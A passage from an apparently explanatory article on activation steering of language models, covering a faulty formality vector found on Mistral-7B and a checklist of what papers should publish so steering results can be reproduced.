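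steerbench's curves also exposed a faulty vector. Formality on Mistral-7B barely responded to steering in either direction, which looked like resistance. But when bamdad rebuilt the vector from different subsets of the examples, the versions had cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 with one another. bamdad calls the vector noise. Unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have cosines near zero, though, so the procedure may have found a fairly consistent axis with an unstable sign. Since neither direction changed formality much, that axis probably represents something else.

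### What to publish

A paper that reports the following would let another team repeat its intervention and convert the strength to other units.

- The steering vector as a file, with its length. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision.
- The coefficient α, the formula that uses it, and any additional multiplier.
- The exact hook point, such as "the output of block 15, counting from 0", with the name and version of each library.
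- The tokens steered, including whether they cover the first token, the chat template and the rest of the prompt.
- The mean and median residual norm at the hook point, with the texts and tokens used to measure them.
- For an SAE feature, the exact release, the decoder norm, the input scaling and the treatment of the reconstruction error.
- The feature's maximum activation and the dataset it came from.
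- The numerical precision, temperature, penalties, random seed and maximum answer length.
- The behavior and text quality at every strength tested, instead of only at the best one.

The vector and the hook point are the most important items for an open model, because another team can use them to measure the norms itself. The full curve is harder to replace, because the team would have to generate and score all the text again, possibly with a judge model that is no longer available.
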